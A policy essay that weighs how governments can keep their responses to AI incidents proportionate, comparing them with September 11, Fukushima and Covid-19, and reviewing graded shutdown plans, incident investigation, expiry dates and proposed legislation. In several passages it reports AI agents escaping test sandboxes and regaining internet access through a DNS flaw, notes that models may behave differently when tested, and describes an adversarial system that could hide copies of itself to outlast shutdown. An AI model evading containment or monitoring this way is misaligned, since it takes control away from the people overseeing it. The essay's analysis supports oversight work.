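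American officials reasoned in a similar way in 2001. The September 11 attacks made further and worse attacks seem more likely. According to the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a Libyan informant also told the CIA that a Pakistani group called UTN had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons, which raised the possibility that it had made al-Qaeda the same offer. It was reasonable to take the danger more seriously, but officials were wrong to stop weighing the evidence after that. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes Cheney's one percent doctrine as separating analysis from action, so that suspicion alone could justify a response.

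An AI incident is easier to investigate in one respect, because researchers can often rerun the same model under different conditions. Anthropic did this with one of the break-ins involving its models, and the results made the company take the model's behaviour more seriously. A government that waited a few weeks for such tests could base its response on a much better estimate of how serious the incident was than the first one.

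### "Warning shots: a theory"

In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, a post from August 2026, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger disputes the common view that governments will act on AI only after it causes a disaster like Chernobyl or September 11. He thinks people are comparing AI with the wrong kind of event. Politicians could mostly wait for those disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including leaders, and a smaller one might not come first. Krueger argues that leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

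He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had set one off. He adds that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and that job losses could also create the political will to stop AI.

A commenter on the post replies that most people's beliefs are partly emotional and change when something visceral happens. According to the commenter, people find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. A vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster, so the commenter does not think a real one is necessary.

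*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives Krueger some support. A talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject tended to change their minds more. But an audience with a median estimate of 50% before the talk is not typical of voters, and it is much easier to raise an estimate on a survey than to give up a profitable technology.

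The earlier cases suggest that personal danger does not reliably make leaders respond well. The fourth plane hijacked on September 11 was probably heading for the Capitol or the White House, and the government's response was very strong but partly misdirected. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, was in intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, and his government was still slow to act that autumn. Nuclear weapons are also a difficult example for Krueger's argument. The American government took them seriously before the first explosion, but it responded by building them, partly because it feared Germany would build them first.

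Krueger's claim that a warning may never come is also open to dispute. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it has become weaker because AI systems' abilities are uneven and progress may be gradual. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that view, though one warning does not guarantee that a clearer one will follow. If leaders come to share Krueger's fear, a strong response will become more likely, whether or not it is a good one.

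### A cause that can adapt to the response

Tsunamis do not adapt when a town builds a sea wall. The coronavirus changed, but through random mutation, and each new variant took months to spread. Terrorists adapt on purpose. After hijacking became harder, al-Qaeda's recruits tried explosives hidden in shoes, drinks bottles and underwear.

AI agents can find a way round a new defence much faster. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's models got online again in September 2026, despite security upgrades made since July, by using a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agents may not have intended to defeat the upgrades. A system trained with rewards for completing tasks may find whatever gap exists if it makes enough attempts.

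A response that exactly fits the last incident may therefore be too small for the next one, or may keep costing money after systems have learned to evade it. Unlike health ministries, developers can have copies of a system attack a new defence before relying on it. That test works less well if the system recognises it and behaves differently.

The people who build AI adapt too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a limit on computing power alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. It therefore also proposes restricting some research, and expresses hope that the restriction can be fairly narrow. The concern is legitimate, but the proposal shows how a rule about a few very large computers could grow into control over what scientists may study. Japan and Germany closed their reactors without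 needing to restrict physics research.

### Months instead of decades

Germany's nuclear reactors changed little in the 23 years between the phase-out agreement of 2000 and the last closure, but AI models change within months. The American government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and their successors were in use by 3 September, according to the outage report *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026). A rule written for a particular model can be out of date before a court hears the first challenge to it.

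Ordinary legislation moves more slowly than AI development. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were already debating the bill. If laws take three years to pass and new models take a few months to develop, officials will be tempted to use emergency orders, which they can issue quickly but may base on thin evidence.

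Fast progress also makes waiting more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues against delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and a pause has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. Meanwhile, advanced chips keep spreading around the world, which makes them harder to track. But uncertainty about timing also counts against an early halt, which might begin many years before it was needed. The paper accepts that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

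Covid-19 spread so fast in March 2020 that a week's delay could multiply infections several times over, whereas a week spent investigating an AI incident will usually matter much less. An AI system spreading through computer networks would be an exception, and the pandemic would then be the better precedent for how quickly officials need to act.

### What stops working when AI is switched off

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had serious faults at the same time for about three hours. Cornelißen notes that programmers using AI agents could not switch to another service because all the obvious alternatives were down. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) includes Google's Gemini among the failures and remarks that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can put off most work for three hours but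 not for three months.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the nearest thing to an experiment. The country's data protection authority imposed it at the end of March 2023 and lifted it about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban.

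Later research makes such a large effect doubtful. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work, although programmers resolved fewer reported problems. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data on more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries and found that the effects depended on the developers' experience. The paper also notes that people can easily get round a sudden ban with a VPN, which hides their location, but that doing so disrupts their work.

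Businesses rely on AI much more now than they did in 2023. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects complaints about failing services. Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption to four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. It counted a day as major disruption if a service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints for the whole period. A service with fast-growing use would pass that threshold more often even if it had not become less reliable, so the figures are better evidence of growing dependence than of worsening faults.

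If a government withdraws one model, most users can switch to another, as Anthropic's customers could in June. But the replacement may have weaker safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remain available after almost any order to a company. Switching to a model with weaker safeguards may resemble Germany's replacement of nuclear power with coal, though nobody has measured how much harm it would do.

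Switching off all advanced AI would be more like losing electricity than losing a single product. The more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, the more harm a shutdown would do, and the less likely governments will be to order one.

### Rivals, investors and the case for more AI

A country that stops developing AI might fall behind in an arms race, whereas Germany did not when it closed its reactors. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Companies have a similar problem. OpenAI has said its own pauses hurt its competitive position, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its plan for all developers to meet the same standards before going further.

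Even willing companies may find it hard to slow down together. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and he hoped others would follow. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) notes that an agreement between competitors could face antitrust challenges. The Next Web reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock market listings, which give many more people a financial interest in rapid progress.

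How long a leader can pause alone before a follower overtakes it is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the limit at about 12 months, but this is mostly an assumption, because its model is set up so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The pauses of 2026 were much shorter, lasting days or weeks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, even when it has rivals, if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. For example, suppose two equally matched countries are racing for a prize worth 100 points, and a halt that both respect is worth 30 points to each. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, racing is worth 45 points on average, minus a tenth of the harm from losing control. The halt is better only if that harm exceeds 150 points. If an incident raises the chance to 36%, the halt is better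 as long as the harm exceeds about 6 points.

The result depends on each country trusting the other to stop, because a country that halts alone gives up the benefits of winning the race and still faces most of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes founded since as signs that states are moving towards such a halt. That evidence is weak, since signing a declaration requires a government to give up almost nothing.

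An AI incident can increase investment in AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post that supports a halt, argues that a warning helps only if it turns people against further development. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign that used Claude, then argued that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. A military success with AI would probably make other armies want more of it. Nuclear accidents had no such effect, because building more reactors doesn't protect anyone from a reactor accident. The response to September 11 is a closer precedent, since the attacks led to more spending on the armed forces and intelligence agencies that had failed to prevent them.

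The industry's influence does not guarantee a weak response, though. Japan's nuclear companies were close to their regulators, and all their reactors still stopped.

### Can a pause be undone?

Economists have long argued that it is worth giving something up to keep a decision reversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, waiting for more information has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out (summarised in *Metis AI*, 2026).

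Suppose a company has a new model with a 36% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would bring $5 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $10 billion of permanent harm if it is not. Releasing it now would lose $0.4 billion on average, and never releasing it would gain nothing. Now suppose the company could pause for a month of testing, at a cost of $1 billion, and learn for certain whether the model is safe. The pause would gain $2.2 billion on average, because the company could then release the model only if it is safe. If the tests revealed nothing, the pause would waste $1 billion.

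Short AI pauses, such as OpenAI's in the autumn and Italy's ban, have been easy to reverse so far. The June order was harder to undo completely. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

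A short AI pause can be lifted, but nobody can undo a war's deaths, and Germany has been demolishing its old reactors. This is a strong reason to accept a higher risk of overreaction with a short AI pause than with a war. It does not apply to attacks on data centres or to long moratoriums, and a company or country that lost its lead during a pause might never regain it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

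| | September 11 | Fukushima | Covid-19 | AI incident | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a larger danger | Real but exaggerated | Some for Japan, little for Germany | Strong and visible within days | Possibly strong, hard to measure | Holds best for September 11 |
| Leaders' own lives at risk | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Only in the worst cases | Breaks for most incidents |
| Cause adapts | Deliberately | No | By mutation | Sometimes within a single training run | Breaks for Fukushima |
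| Pace of the danger | Years | Decades | Days | Usually months | Breaks for Fukushima |
| Loss from the response | Lives and money | Cheap, clean electricity | Schooling, income and freedom | Tools that work increasingly depends on | Holds partly for Fukushima |
| Rivalry and industry | Did little to restrain the response | Did not prevent closures | Did not prevent lockdowns | Strongly favour continuing | Breaks for all three |
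| Reversibility | Very low | Moderate in Japan, low in Germany | High for rules, low for lost schooling | High for short pauses, low for attacks | Breaks for short pauses |

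## Can a response to an AI incident be kept in proportion?

Governments can probably keep their responses to small AI incidents in proportion if they decide beforehand who may act, on what evidence and for how long. Doing so after a large incident would be much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to tell a false alarm from the start of a catastrophe. The main proposals are response plans graded by severity, investigations, expiry dates for emergency measures, laws passed in advance, and efforts to make society better able to withstand harm. Governments and other industries have tried most of these, with mixed results.

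### Automatic halts and authorised escalation

In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, published an unusually detailed graded plan, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, or people come to depend on them too much, but no system is trying to escape. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it.

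He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, meaning automatic halts that engineers prepare in advance and can easily reset. He recommends escalation against an adversary, with officials authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the danger is over. Both approaches have three classes of severity.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no restriction of infrastructure | Kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
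| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denying the system computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting off power and production |

The incidents of 2026 all seem to belong in Class 0, since companies could stop their own systems without shutting down anyone else's. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic halts are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be disastrous.

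He cites stock markets as a model. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit-breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Trading stopped at 7% on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It resumed each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A review by exchanges and investment firms found that the halts had worked as intended, with little sign that investors had rushed to sell before them. The halts gave investors time to think but did not remove their reasons for selling. The index closed below the halt level on three of the four days, and it kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced much more support for lending.

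Trading halts worked less well in China, where exchanges began in January 2016 to pause trading after a 5% fall and to close for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before they were locked in, and regulators dropped the system. Automatic protection can also spread a failure. In August 2003, relays in the north-eastern United States and Canada disconnected overloaded power lines, which shifted the load onto other lines and overloaded them too. About 50 million people lost electricity.

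A stock exchange can base an automatic trading halt on an index that everyone accepts and that updates every second. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI system is out of control, so an automatic halt has to rely on signs such as unusual network traffic, which harmless programs also produce. Such halts are therefore best suited to a single training run or data centre, where a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI's central halt system is of this kind.

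For larger measures, Gruetzemacher suggests that officials act once an incident has done roughly as much damage as containment would. The rule is sensible when nobody knows how long the damage will continue, even though it resembles the raw comparison. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion and stops all further harm. If the damage ends at $3 billion, officials following the rule never order the shutdown. If the damage continues, they order it at $10 billion and the total loss is $20 billion, twice the loss if they had acted at once. The rule therefore never costs more than double the best choice in hindsight.

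That guarantee no longer holds if the damage comes in one irreversible step. A system might do almost nothing visible for a month and then cause a catastrophe, and the rule would have given officials no reason to act beforehand. For Class 2 measures, Gruetzemacher instead asks whether the threat exceeds the near-certain harm from the shutdown, which is closer to the net-harm test.

Escalation may also be hard to end. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could hide copies of itself on home computers and restart when it detected officials relaxing their restrictions. Officials would have to show that no copies remained, which may be impossible. He notes that the surest method is to leave some measures in place indefinitely, but doubts that governments would do so after anything short of a near-existential disaster.

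### No agreed threshold for an emergency

A graded response plan works only if people can tell which grade applies. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks handle escalation differently, and experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and which warning signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which few outsiders check, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

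Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. The federal guidance of October 2026 met part of the first request by defining a control incident, but that definition mainly helps a company decide what to record and report. A government would need a much higher threshold for shutting down a network.

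A clear threshold can also measure the wrong thing. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, the World Health Organization's pandemic scale measured only how far the virus had spread. The organisation's declaration of a pandemic that June activated contracts under which several governments had promised to buy vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, but fewer than one in ten French people received the vaccine. A scale that counted how many computers an AI system had reached would have the same flaw, because a harmless program can spread widely while a dangerous one stays in a single data centre.

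### Investigating incidents as aviation does

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a legal system for reporting and investigating incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, divides it into three phases:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
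2. The developer reports an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and a government agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. The agency looks for the root cause, with access to the model and its records. It can then require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

This definition includes near misses but excludes most ordinary malfunctions. But a developer can reduce the number of reportable incidents by claiming very little. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release. The proposal also covers only released models, so it would have missed most of the break-ins of 2026, which happened during companies' tests. Ortega says developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well.

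American nuclear operators already work under similar rules. They must report an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity, and must report some failures of safety equipment even when nothing else has gone wrong. In 2024 a Connecticut plant reported that part of its backup containment had not worked for eight hours, although no accident was under way.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, but the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, so investigators can criticise the rules without criticising their own work. American law also largely bars people from using the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar protection for AI investigations could reduce companies' fear that a candid account will be used against them in court.

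Ortega's own examples show that an investigation doesn't guarantee a response that addresses the cause. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Investigators blamed the captain's wrong reaction to a stall warning. After pressure from the victims' families, Congress asked for a higher minimum of flying experience for co-pilots, and the aviation authority raised it from 190 hours to 1,500. Both pilots already had more than 2,000 hours, so the rule would not have excluded either of them.

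Ortega says that changes should be proportionate to the threat but doesn't say how an agency should judge this. Speed is another difficulty. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, regulators needed five years to research, draft and issue new fire rules, and rules for AI that took that long would be out of date well before they were issued.

### Expiry dates and the Patriot Act

If officials must act before they know much, an expiry date can at least force them to reconsider. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it set 16 of the law's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004, six times between 2009 and 2019. All three lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks.

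Secrecy made the renewals less meaningful. The public learned only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the government was using one of the powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An official privacy board reported the next year that it had found no case where this programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The renewal deadline did help, but only once people knew what they were voting on. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power was again due to expire.

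Renewal can also become harder each time. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it by a majority vote, and any further extension needs 60%. But a strict limit on one power is of little use if officials can do much the same under another. During Covid-19, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead, and a minister renewed it month after month for about two years.

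Expiry dates should work better for AI than for surveillance, because a restriction on a particular model soon becomes irrelevant. An order like the one against Anthropic's models in June could expire after 30 days unless officials published their evidence and an outside body agreed that the danger remained. An expiry date would not limit a response that is over in an hour, such as an attack on a data centre.

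### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Legislators have more time to argue about thresholds and limits before a crisis than during one. In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to pass narrow rules for advanced AI within 18 months. It warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk" regulation that slowed progress without preventing harm. The 18 months ended in April 2026 without a comprehensive US federal law on AI.

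Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Two days later the government sent the letter that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The letter was close to what Anthropic had warned about, except that it was not a new law.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements. Later reports and commentary, including Parekh's, describe them in more detail:

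- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
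- An agency would hold back models that passed set levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try its own 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Parekh compares the evaluators to the officials who supervise American banks from inside. Those officials can notice problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The AI evaluators would need an agency willing to use its power to block a model.

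David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the large companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that such rules impose fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small, customised models cannot. He has a point if the rules apply to everyone, because a compliance bill of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with annual sales of $20 billion, but all the revenue of one with sales of $20 million.

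But Amodei's proposal is for frontier models, and legislators could exempt the rest. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. The exemption would therefore have to depend on what a model can do rather than on who makes it. Sacks's charge fits the cost of audits much better than it fits the waiting period. A wait gives rivals time to catch up, so it is an odd thing for a leading company to want if it aims to keep them out.

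Other critics worry more about the government. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) points out that Amodei would give regulators more power only months after the administration targeted his company. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. Amodei's answer, like Anthropic's in June, is a defined process for blocking a model. This would improve on the June letter, but the government might keep acting by letter unless the new law also restricted its older powers.

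The plan has made little progress so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and VandeHei and Allen report no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some are preparing a bill, but it will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

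### Extraordinary intervention or resilience?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the search for the right restrictions distracts governments from a better defence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features of an "extraordinary" intervention. It is precautionary, which means it responds to harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. It also bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

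The June order, issued after their essay, had all three. It responded to a jailbreak with no known victims, it applied to a company and its customers rather than to attackers, and the department issued it without consulting others. Amodei's proposed law would also be precautionary, but it would at least go through Congress.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying people to find software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies fix them. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work wherever the threat comes from. They argue that restrictions on AI companies help for only a few months, until similar abilities become widely available, so governments would have to keep adding more. They recall that the United States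 once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who largely accepts their view that AI has so far affected jobs and growth like a normal technology, but not their view of its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) describes the fear that AI systems will learn to build better versions of themselves and quickly develop abilities that overwhelm laws and governments. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this process begins by 2028. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, he writes that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies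 from selling dangerous products. They take him to support such regulations and complain that he does not say where the regulations should end.

The case for resilience is strongest for misuse, the main subject of their essay. If a terrorist uses a chatbot, the company that made it is at most indirectly responsible. But if a company's own system breaks out of a test, the company is responsible, so restricting the company no longer has the second mark. Resilience also helps less against a system that can search for remaining weaknesses.

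Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. The same obstacles helped defeat the 2021 pandemic plan. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments that fail to invest in resilience now will be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions later.

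### Cheaper shutdowns and false alarms

Gruetzemacher also recommends resilience, but partly for a different purpose. He wants societies to store food, secure supplies of medicine and strengthen power systems so that they could survive an emergency shutdown. Officials would then be more likely to order one, because they would know the harm was bearable. He counts this as an advantage, which it would be in a real emergency, but it would also lead officials to cause needless harm in a false alarm.

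Suppose an uncontrolled AI system would do $1 trillion of damage, and a shutdown would certainly stop it. If the shutdown costs $100 billion, officials should order it only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. If better preparation cuts the cost to $10 billion, that threshold falls to 1%. Now suppose there are 20 alarms, and officials give each a 5% chance of being real.

| | Shutdown costs $100 billion | Shutdown costs $10 billion |
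|---|---|---|
| What officials do | Never shut down | Shut down 20 times |
| Average total loss if the 5% estimate is right | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Average total loss if the true chance is 0.1% | $20 billion | $200 billion |

In this example, preparation saves $800 billion if officials are right about the danger, but makes things ten times worse if they exaggerate it fifty-fold. It is worthwhile as long as they overestimate the danger by less than a factor of five. It is also worthwhile if frightened officials would have ordered all 20 shutdowns even at the higher price, because each mistaken shutdown then does a tenth of the harm. The value of cheaper shutdowns therefore depends on how well officials can recognise a real emergency, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework.

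He says that the effect applies only to adversarial incidents, since automatic circuit-breakers trip without anyone's approval. But somebody has to set the level at which they trip, and will probably set it lower if false alarms do little harm.

In 2018 a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company, started a fire that killed 85 people. In October 2019 the company cut off power to more than two million people during high winds so that its lines could not start another. It has since installed switches that let it black out smaller areas. From 2021 it also made the automatic breakers on many lines more sensitive. By the company's own figures, this cut the number of fires those lines started by about two thirds, but the lines had more than 2,000 outages in 2022, some of which would have happened anyway.

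The company can count its fires and outages each year and adjust the settings. AI developers and governments have not yet had enough incidents to do the same for a large shutdown, but they could start with small ones by recording how often each monitor raises an alarm and how many alarms turn out to be real.
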